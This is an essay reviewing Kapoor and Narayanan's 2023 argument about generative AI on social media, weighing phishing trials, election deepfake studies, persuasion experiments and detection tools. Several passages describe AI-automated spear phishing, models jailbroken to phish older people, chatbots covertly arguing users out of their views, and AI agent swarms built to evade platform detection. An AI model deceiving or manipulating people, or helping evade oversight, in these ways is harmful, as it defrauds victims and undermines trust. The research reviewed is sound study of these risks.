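# Kapoor and Narayanan on preparing for generative AI on social media

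## What the essay says and how it ranks malicious uses

"How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media" is an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published it on 16 June 2023. Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request, and the essay considers how companies, ordinary users and criminals were likely to use them on social media. Kapoor was then a doctoral candidate, and Narayanan was a professor who had spent the year as a visiting researcher at the institute. They also wrote a newsletter together, AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology.

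OpenAI had released ChatGPT a little over six months earlier, and much of the public debate about it was fearful. In May 2023 the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had warned in The Atlantic that AI was about to make social media much more toxic. Kapoor and Narayanan cite that article at the start as an example of the fear that harmful AI-generated content will soon fill the platforms. They share some of the worry but think people are focusing on the wrong dangers.

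Kapoor and Narayanan saw two gaps in the discussion. Journalists, ethics researchers and civil society groups concentrated on malicious use, meaning use by people who intend harm, and paid too little attention to companies and ordinary users who cause harm unintentionally. Public interest groups also focused on resisting bad deployments of AI and seldom asked which applications might be worth building. More than half of the essay is about these neglected subjects, but it begins with malicious uses because Kapoor and Narayanan thought that some of the fears were overblown and were drawing attention away from worse problems. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, their newsletter's summary of the essay, gives deepfake pornography, in which AI puts a real person into sexual images, as an example of an urgent problem that was getting too little attention.

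### The four-factor test

Kapoor and Narayanan start by asking what is new. Anyone skilled with Photoshop could already make almost anything look real, so the fact that criminals use AI does not show that AI has made matters worse. The newsletter calls their way of sorting the cases a "four-factor test". The essay presents the results as a table, in which a fuller row means that generative AI can do more harm in that area and that new defences need more attention. Four considerations recur in the argument, and the wording here comes from the essay's prose, not from the headings of its table:

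- whether AI gives attackers a new capability or only makes an old one cheaper;
- how large the saving is, and whether it falls on the step that used to hold attackers back;
- whether the harm depends on scale or wide distribution, or a single victim is enough;
- how well existing defences work.

Kapoor and Narayanan attach no weights or thresholds to these criteria, so the test works as a checklist, and two careful people could score the same crime differently. It also measures something narrower than total harm, so a very harmful crime can rank low if AI changed little about it and good defences were already in place.

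| Malicious use | New capability? | Saving for the attacker | Does harm need scale or distribution? | Existing defences | Need for new attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | No | Large for making it, none for spreading it | Yes | Useful, but platforms have cut them back | Low |
| Spear phishing | No | Some, in writing the message | Yes, according to the essay | Strong | Low |
| Nonconsensual intimate imagery | Partly: convincing video on a laptop | Large | No | Inadequate | High |
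| Voice-cloning scams | Yes: live imitation of a voice | Large | No, though the essay hedges | Partial | High |

The essay ranks disinformation, false content spread to deceive, low among malicious uses because distributing it costs far more than making it.

Spear phishing means sending a message tailored to one person that poses as a trusted source in order to steal data or money. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that large language models (LLMs) make such messages easier to write, and they reproduce one that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote given only a man's name and the fact that he was a researcher. But they argue that the attack must still get past several defences. The email provider may recognise the message as phishing and never deliver it. Varying the wording helps the attacker only slightly, if at all, because filters also examine the sender, other metadata, and the link or attachment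 that every attack has to carry. If the message does arrive and the recipient clicks, the browser may block the page, as browsers have been able to do since the mid-2000s, and the operating system has protections against files from the internet. Studies that count a click as a successful attack therefore leave out these later defences.

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Here too, people could make fakes with Photoshop before AI, but AI has cut the time and money needed so much that a personal laptop can now produce deepfake video, which used to be prohibitively expensive. The third factor matters most here, because a fake sexual image can cause severe distress even if few people see it, and blackmailers have used such images to extort money from victims who feared wider release. Kapoor and Narayanan list some defences,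 including platform rules and StopNCII, a service that helps victims get images removed, but judge them inadequate. Images come down slowly, pursuing the person who made them is expensive, and neither remedy undoes the effect of the threat.

Kapoor and Narayanan's figures for NCII predate the image generators that prompted the essay, and they say the number of deepfakes may since have become far higher. In 2019, pornography made up 96% of the deepfakes in circulation online, and more than 90% of the victims were women. By July 2020, members of one Telegram group that traded in sexualised images of women had publicly posted more than 100,000 deepfakes. The 96% is a share of deepfakes, so it does not measure how many women or schoolchildren have been victims, and it could fall while the number of victims rose if other kinds of deepfake grew faster. The high ranking of NCII does not depend on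 that figure, because the argument from the single victim holds at any level of prevalence. The later scandal over sexualised images that people made with Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, fits that argument.

In a voice-cloning scam, the caller imitates a relative or colleague and asks for money at once. Tools on the market in 2023 could copy a voice from about a minute of recording. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an employee who transferred 220,000 euros to a foreign account because he thought his boss had authorised it, and elderly parents who paid 21,000 Canadian dollars towards what they believed were their 39-year-old son's legal fees. Other callers demanded a $1 million ransom for a 15-year-old girl, but her parents found out she was safe before paying. Better filtering of scam calls and public education might help. Kapoor and Narayanan consider education the most robust remedy,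 but a difficult one.

Kapoor and Narayanan rate voice cloning as a new capability because earlier tools were worse, harder to get and unable to work in real time. Their most expensive example fits this rating poorly because it dates from 2019. It is evidently the fraud that Emilio Ferrara describes, in which a British energy firm lost $243,000 to a scam using a synthetic version of a German chief executive's voice. A determined criminal could already clone a voice before the tools of 2023, which increased the number of criminals who could do it.

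In a footnote, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it is debatable whether voice scams are dangerous on a small scale. They think they are, partly because the calls distress even people who do not pay, and partly because they expect these scams to succeed more often than spear phishing, given the existing defences against phishing. The second reason shows a weakness in the test. Spear phishing also targets one person at a time, and one success can be enough. If it "needs scale" and a phone scam does not, the difference must be in the success rate, which depends on the defences. The third factor then adds nothing to the fourth, and the low rank for spear phishing depends almost entirely on the claim that filters, browsers and operating systems stop it.

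### Phishing trials and what a click measures

Researchers have since run several trials in which real people received AI-written phishing emails. In August 2023, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, against 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules called the V-Triad. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For each person in one group, an AI system searched the web, wrote a profile, then composed and sent an email with no human help. In that group 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, while 12% clicked on an ordinary phishing email. Heiding,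 Lermen and colleagues (2026) reported the same click rates in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in June. Each group had only about 25 members, so one person's click changed the group's rate by roughly four percentage points.

The tie with the experts also calls for caution, because the experts sent their whole group a single email about research posts for students of any discipline, while the AI wrote a new message for each target. A much larger trial compared AI with a person who researched each target. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The software started from an email address, collected search engine results, and used small open models on the researchers' own hardware to write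 a profile and then an email. Of 3,310 such emails, 330 (10.0%) led to a click. The click rate was about 4% for generic phishing emails and 24.2% for a security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, using the same kind of public information.

On that evidence, a skilled person still wrote a better lure than the software did. But Czybik and colleagues regard 10% as a lower bound, because they avoided the stronger commercial models and the university had told staff that a phishing exercise was coming. Their main finding, that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, is less secure. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public presence on the web, while most who received a generic one had none. Smaller control groups of people with a web presence clicked on generic emails at rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, which narrows the advantage of personalisation.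 That advantage almost disappeared among people with the most public information, only 6.3% of whom clicked on the personalised version. When the models had more material, they paraphrased more and drifted from the details, and the emails became less specific.

The change in cost is easier to establish. Each personalised email in the German trial cost about three cents. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about four cents in 2024, and found that doing the research and writing by hand took 34 minutes per target. The US Government Accountability Office's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* cites an academic estimate that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that cheap writing does not matter if writing was never the obstacle. That is plausible for mass phishing, but the time needed to research each target is what confined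 spear phishing to valuable ones. A criminal who once had to choose ten executives can now send a personalised email to every employee.

The evidence on filters, the next barrier, is mixed. When Heiding and colleagues tried old spam as their comparison email, many mail programs blocked it, often because users had already reported its text or links, and they had to keep revising it until it got through. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan on the strength of filters, but it also suggests why fresh wording might help an attacker more than they allowed. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, obtained records from a large public university, where automatic filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934, or about 5%. Czybik and colleagues put their sender on the filter's list of approved addresses for their trial. When they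 tested the university's commercial filter without that approval, it flagged 1 of their 3,949 emails.

That last result is the strongest evidence against the low ranking, though it comes from one product at one institution and covers only the start of a campaign. Czybik and colleagues point out that once defenders had noticed the pattern in the sender names, they would have been able to identify the emails. Kapoor and Narayanan had this kind of signal in mind, one that doesn't depend on the wording, but an attacker who needs only a few victims may have finished before defenders notice it.

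Critics of phishing research still have a point about the last step, from click to theft. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California and describe 12 of them as "compromised". Those 12 people opened a link, which led to a page explaining the study. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) is further from a real attack, because its participants chose in a survey what they would do with a message, and the paper warns that such a choice is not observed clicking. Bethany and colleagues came closest to measuring a loss. They sent phishing emails to 9,129 university employees, some written by GPT-4 and others by a communications professional, and recorded who clicked and who then typed in login details. GPT-4 did about as well as the professional. But the emails bypassed the university's filters by design,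 since they imitated messages from a colleague's hijacked account, and the login page was the university's own test page, so there was no reason for a browser to block it.

No trial has therefore sent AI-written phishing through the whole set of defences and counted the thefts, and ethics boards would be unlikely to allow one. Real incidents show that attackers do get through. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, one phishing attack took over seven accounts in an attempt to divert payments overseas, and cleaning up cost an estimated $73,500. Nobody has shown that AI had any part in it. Security firms also report that spear phishing does disproportionate damage. Barracuda Networks, which Czybik and colleagues cite, says it makes up 0.1% of phishing emails and links it to 66% of data breaches, though the company sells email protection and so has an interest in such a figure.

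Kapoor and Narayanan were right that clicking a phishing link does not by itself mean that anything has been stolen. They probably ranked spear phishing too low, because they treated email filters as a reliable barrier and did not consider what happens when attackers can research individual targets at almost no cost. Their practical advice holds up better than the ranking. They wanted organisations to strengthen their existing defences, and Czybik and colleagues recommend much the same: a second login factor on every important service, accounts with no more access than their owners need, and networks built so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. None of these measures depends on recognising that a machine wrote the email. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of these researchers work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise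 some accounts.

### What victims report losing

Official statistics offer a rough check on the high rank for voice scams. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints about internet crime, and its 2025 report was the first to include a section on AI. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of nearly $893 million, and named voice clones among the scammers' tools. AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes that the total includes "family in distress" calls of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan described, and that older adults accounted for $352 million of the losses. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that such scams might work especially well on older people. Older adults' share of the losses, about two-fifths, is consistent with that prediction but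 does not establish it without a comparison to their share of losses from other frauds.

The AI-linked losses are about 4% of the $20.877 billion that PPC Land gives as the year's total. Investment scams account for $632 million of them, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves about $261 million for everything else, including cloned voices. Fake emergency calls can ruin a family, but they cannot be the main way Americans report losing money to AI-assisted fraud.

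The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, and they probably undercount some crimes more than others, because they include only complaints that mention AI and so depend on what the victim noticed. A woman who gets a call from her son and later learns that he never made it has good reason to suspect a cloned voice, but someone who typed a password into a fake login page cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the email. The statistics therefore cannot show that voice cloning does more damage than AI-written phishing, and the essay's ranking of the two remains a judgement.

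Investment fraud also has no row in the essay's table. Kapoor and Narayanan said that their examples were not the only malicious uses, but this omission matters because their test works badly for this kind of fraud. In a typical scheme, scammers find people through social media, sometimes with a deepfake of a celebrity, and steer them to a fake trading platform. Google DeepMind (2024) linked scams and fraud to celebrity scam advertisements as well as to phishing when it mapped the misuse of generative AI. Such advertisements need wide distribution, which counts towards a low rank under the third factor. Yet each victim can lose their life savings, and social media companies sell that distribution to advertisers.

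## Judging whether AI makes disinformation worse

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for ranking disinformation low also centres on distribution. In the 2023 essay they accept that generative AI makes false text, images and video much cheaper to produce, and may help propagandists write more fluently for people in other countries. But they argue that producing falsehoods was already cheap, and that AI does nothing to reduce the main expense, which is getting them into people's feeds. They add that people tend to exaggerate how well past campaigns worked.

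The argument depends heavily on the claim about reach. Suppose a campaign has $100,000 and spends $1,000 of it, or 1%, on making content, and the rest on accounts, advertisements and paid promoters. If AI makes the content free, the campaign saves 1%. If AI also halves the cost of reaching people, the campaign saves $1,000 plus half of $99,000, or 50.5% of its budget. In general, if production takes a share *p* of the budget, and AI cuts production costs by a fraction *s* and reach costs by a fraction *r*, the saving is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*. When *p* is 1%, *s* hardly matters. The argument is strong as long as *r* stays near zero, which requires that cheap content doesn't make it easier to reach people.

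Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate the argument with a hoax from 2023, in which a Twitter account posted an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon denied the story, but it caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. A photoshopped picture or an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well, and a digital artist could have made a better image in ten minutes. The hoax depended on the blue check that made the account look like a news organisation, and on the verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that shared the post. Kapoor and Narayanan blame Twitter for destroying the check's value as a sign of authenticity.

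The hoax is good evidence that AI was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that reaching a large audience is hard, because this hoaxer did it with few resources. Platforms partly determine how hard it is, and they can make it easier without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about the 2024 election. They expected many more deepfakes, and wrote that if these reached voters, one major reason would be that platforms had rolled back their protections.

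To judge the effects of past campaigns, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on research into the Russian accounts that tried to influence the 2016 US election. Gregory Eady and colleagues published the main measurement in 2023. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the operation's content and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues caution that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, and that people ran the operation by hand, whereas AI could change its cost and pace.

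### From the LLaMA leak to the 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan first made the argument in March 2023, in a newsletter post called *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. Someone had just leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to researchers, and many experts expected a wave of scams and disinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that slightly weaker models had been available for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use except a research study. They doubted that such use was going unreported, since people had reported plenty of non-malicious misuse, such as students cheating on homework. They said they could be wrong and proposed to defer to the evidence. If reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months, they argued, people should rethink the risk.

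A colleague, Matt Salganik, asked whether malicious use might simply be harder to detect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that this was possible but implausible, because software that recognises AI text works fairly well on large collections even when it misjudges single items. Salganik's question was a good one, since a propagandist has more reason to avoid detection than a student does. One documented case began in September 2023, when a Russian-linked news site started rewriting its stories with AI, although it used an OpenAI model rather than LLaMA.

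The March post also contains a caveat that the June essay does not develop. Two research papers had stressed that a personalised conversation can be much more persuasive than a single untargeted message. Kapoor and Narayanan called the ability to hold such conversations "probably the biggest threat" from language models, for both disinformation and fraud. The June essay instead discusses disinformation as something people see in a feed.

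The 2024 elections allowed a larger test. In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a study of every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide. They coded each case by whether it showed intent to deceive. A fake recording of a candidate counted as deceptive, while a parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question, or a candidate's openly translated speech did not. For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor.

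Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. One Californian candidate, who had lost his voice to laryngitis, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. None of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to imitate. The article at first said that most AI use was not deceptive, but they later corrected this. The non-deceptive share is exactly half, or 39 of 74 if four financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians are excluded.

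The best-known case is a robocall before the New Hampshire primary, in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have made the call, since it played a fixed recording. They add that it could work only on someone who believed the president was calling them personally. They also cite the News Literacy Project's count of misinformation about the US election, in which cheap fakes, misleading media made without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In one example from India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

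The study has clear limits. WIRED could list only the cases that somebody had noticed, which favours viral clips and fakes of famous people over thousands of unremarkable comments from fake accounts. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a footnote that many entries may be missing, but note that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had only 133. They also did the coding and the cost estimates themselves, and they had a published prediction to defend. The estimates also cover only one copy of each item. A fake video might cost a few hundred dollars to make without AI, but a hundred versions in a dozen languages would cost far more.

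Kapoor and Narayanan also changed their explanation of what limits disinformation. In 2023 they pointed to the cost of distribution, but they now mainly emphasise demand. People look for information that fits their worldview, so falsehoods succeed mainly with those who already agree, and extra falsehoods compete for the same people's attention. Cheaper distribution will make disinformation more powerful if distribution is the constraint, but if demand is, it will mostly bring more falsehoods to people who already believe them. The demand argument is therefore the safer of the two, though Kapoor and Narayanan say it may apply best to close, polarised races in which the parties are equally able to contact voters. It also leaves open what a steady supply of falsehoods does to believers, who may become more willing to act on what they already think.

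Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reach the same verdict on the 2023 and 2024 elections. Two of their five reasons are that people are hard to reach in a crowded media environment and hard to persuade. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 40 field experiments, which estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Another experiment removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. Simon had doubted the alarm since 2023, so his agreement is not an independent test of the prediction. The field experiments are stronger support because they measured persuasion in real campaigns. But none of them tested AI, and the advertisements came from ordinary campaigns,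 which are less free to lie than covert ones.

### What AI did for a propaganda site

The Russian-linked site was DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could study it closely because the operators had carelessly left the language model's notes in some articles, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Until 20 September 2023 the site had copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that date it took them largely from Fox News and Russian state media, and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with the slant the operators wanted.

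Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day in the AI period as it had before, excluding the two months just before the change, when output had dropped. The range of topics also widened. The average score on a standard measure of how evenly an article's text spreads over topics rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Both sets made readers agree more with the article's main claim. The older articles did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

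Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site in the same month. They also measured output and persuasiveness but not whether AI brought the site more readers, which matters more for judging the distribution bottleneck. The site's old method, copying and pasting, cost almost nothing, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan. But DC Weekly existed to launder invented stories, and its constant flow of plausible, ordinary news probably served to make it look like a real source for them. One invented story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. If looking like a real source helped such stories spread, cheap content gave them some of their reach, though nobody has shown how much.

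### Paying for reach and faking a crowd

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, dispute Kapoor and Narayanan's account more directly. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. The researchers agree that deceptive political deepfakes were rarer than people had feared, but they explain this by legal risk, reputational risk, and the need for a fake to fit what people already find plausible. One Indian marketer said he would get no more work if others in his small industry caught him doing something shady. Others made their AI images deliberately cartoonish, which kept them out of trouble and, they thought, made the images no less persuasive.

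Daepp and colleagues also say that distribution bottlenecks do little to stop well-funded campaigns, which hire influencers, pay content farms for posts and message voters directly on encrypted apps. This part of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. By bottlenecks they mean limits that platforms impose, such as caps on group size and software that detects bots, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan mean the cost of reaching people, which includes the money a campaign spends on influencers.

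Their account of legal and social consequences is a useful addition because it helps explain why sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements spread widely in both places while political deepfakes stayed few. The ease of making fakes and the difficulty of reaching an audience do not explain this difference. People who make sexual deepfakes seldom face prosecution, and scammers are already criminals with no reputation to protect.

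The interviews also produced the clearest evidence that AI-written text can lower the cost of reaching people. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT wrote more varied captions than a hired writer did, so fact-checkers and other observers were less likely to notice when somebody had paid many accounts to push the same hashtag. Daepp and colleagues call this technique AIPasta, after "copypasta", in which accounts post identical text. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to take the varied posts for a real consensus. In the terms of the invented budget, better content had raised *r* above zero, though the saving was only partial because Indian operators still paid people to post. The evidence is also limited to a practitioner's account, and the study interviewed no creators in Taiwan and did not measure how many people saw the posts.

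Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to take over the posting as well. They describe "swarms" of AI agents, programs that can plan and act by themselves. Each agent would have a lasting identity and a memory, and one operator could run thousands of them. The agents would join receptive communities, like one another's posts and test many versions of a message to see which spread. Platforms often catch fake networks because the accounts behave too much alike, so agents that vary their language and posting times would be harder to catch. If this worked, reaching people could become much cheaper, and the central claim of the 2023 essay would fail.

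The threat from AI swarms is so far mainly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims that may materialize", and they expect platforms to have some reason to intervene if fake accounts drive real users away. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risk in Africa, reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Murero (2026) reviewed the research in November for *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* and found much stronger evidence for AI-assisted writing and partly automated coordination than for fully autonomous campaigns. She warned that covert operations are hard to detect, so a lack of evidence offers little reassurance. Salganik's question raised the same problem, which is harder to dismiss now that AI text is better.

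### Persuasion in conversation

Many experiments now support the March 2023 caveat about personalised conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had nearly 7,000 people discuss British policy questions or a charity donation by text with either an AI model or a person. Leading competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional fundraisers at changing opinions and at raising money for Save the Children.

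The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar effect: belief in a conspiracy theory rose when they told models to argue for it and fell when they told models to argue against it. More reassuringly for social media, the conversations that promoted a conspiracy had little effect on the mock posts participants wrote afterwards, so the people the AI persuaded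 may do little to spread the belief.

These effects are far larger than anything in the field experiments on campaigning, but the researchers had paid people to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note that a person must receive a message before accepting it, and they count both steps when they compare the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. Conversations in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers say such attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

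Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument.

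Kapoor and Narayanan's two positions of 2023 fit together better than they may have realised. Conversation is the most persuasive form of AI propaganda, and getting someone to take part in one is a distribution problem. A stranger's bot has to get a voter to talk to it for fifteen minutes. The company that runs a popular chatbot already has users talking to it, and the covert experiment comes closest to that situation. The one-point effect it found is small, but the users hadn't chosen to discuss politics with a persuader, and a company could repeat it across a very large audience. The 2023 essay doesn't consider a propagandist who already owns the channel.

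Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. But Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is still no evidence that the laboratory results carry over to the outside world.

AI has made campaign videos cheap to produce, but most campaigns still pay to get people to see them. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, spending to promote AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections had reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Not all of these ads were disinformation. Fortune described uses ranging from stand-ins for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

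## Choosing defences against harmful fakes

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making fakes harder to produce should achieve little, because production was never the hard part. They describe this approach in a heading as "neither feasible nor useful". But the tools they criticise under that heading (provenance standards, watermarks and classifiers) help people recognise AI content after it is made and don't stop anyone from generating it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue at length against relying on detection but say very little about restricting what a generator will produce, and this gap matters most for sexual deepfakes.

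### Recognising AI content

A provenance standard attaches a signed record to a file, showing where the file came from and what edits people made. The best-known one comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Kapoor and Narayanan object that it is opt-in, so people who want to deceive will ignore it, and that it had seen no meaningful adoption after more than four years of development. They also cite a 2023 experiment by K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues, in which provenance information led people to question tampered media, but missing information sometimes led them to disbelieve honest media.

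The complaint about adoption is now out of date. TikTok joined the C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 and says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to the marketing company Makeinfluence (2026). To do so, it used C2PA records, labels from users and invisible watermarks.

A record helps viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them the result, which platforms often fail to do. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

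Some of these failures come from companies using different marks. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models. Meta's generator marks AI content with a photo-metadata field instead of a C2PA record. Instagram recognised some of its images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Better coordination could fix that, since all these companies have promised to label AI content.

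Provenance records would not fix the problem of people who opt out, but they have another use, which Kapoor and Narayanan come close to recommending. They write that once people can no longer judge a picture by how it looks, the trustworthiness of its source matters much more. A news agency has good reason to sign its photographs, and its signature can help people trust an honest picture even if the system never catches a forger. The main reason for caution is the experiment by Feng and colleagues, which suggests that honest photographers who don't sign may lose trust.

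A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. In a text method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model uses a key to mark, say, half of its vocabulary as "green" before choosing each word, then favours green words. Readers don't notice this, but software with the key can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A passage with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance in fewer than one passage in ten million.

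Kapoor and Narayanan accept that watermarks are accurate, but they object that a determined deceiver can avoid them, because anyone can run and modify the many capable open models. A watermark is good evidence that a particular generator made something, but content without one may still be AI-generated.

The European Union's AI Act has nevertheless required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, as the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains, so the requirement has covered all generators for only a few days. A California law with a similar purpose also took effect in August and requires large providers to offer the public a detector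 for their own output. When Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 providers that month, seven appeared to have no such tool. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

Classifiers look for statistical patterns and don't need a watermark. In 2023 OpenAI's classifier missed about three-quarters of AI-generated text. Kapoor and Narayanan worried more about false alarms than about missed text. A student at the University of California, Davis, had panic attacks after a professor falsely accused them of cheating. A professor at Texas A&M University–Commerce threatened to fail a whole class after asking ChatGPT, which is not a detector, whether the students' work was AI-generated.

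Text classifiers are now much better. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Two flagged none as AI-written, and the third flagged 19, or about 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that leading models wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% in a harder condition.

Those error rates would still matter at a university. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of human writing would flag about 400 of every 10,000 honest essays. Even a detector that made no errors on 495 passages could have a true error rate of around 0.6%, or 60 essays in 10,000. Epoch AI also used established writers instead of students. Cornell University told the news agency AFP that detection was unlikely to provide a workable answer to cheating, according to The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise'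 scam* (2026).

Classifiers could detect AI-generated images and video to some extent in 2023, but Kapoor and Narayanan expected them to fail eventually because generators would keep improving and because AI content is a spectrum. Someone may use AI to generate a whole picture, replace the background of a real one, or just touch up the colours, and a classifier can't determine which of these should count as AI.

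### Following one image to a second platform

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a defence that works no matter how someone made the fake. They want platforms and fact-checking organisations to share fingerprints, which are compact codes for media that people have identified as real, fake or deceptive.

Suppose someone posts a fabricated photograph of a burning bank and it goes viral. A user flags it, and a fact-checker establishes that there was no fire. Software then reduces the picture to a code of, say, 256 ones and zeros that describes its broad visual pattern, and stores the code in a shared database with the verdict. The next day the hoaxer uploads the picture to a second platform, which computes a code for the upload and compares it with the database. A resaved copy might differ from the stored code in 10 of the 256 digits, whereas an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 128,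 so the software reports a match. The second platform then has the verdict before any of its users see the post, and can add a label, remove the picture or ask a moderator to look.

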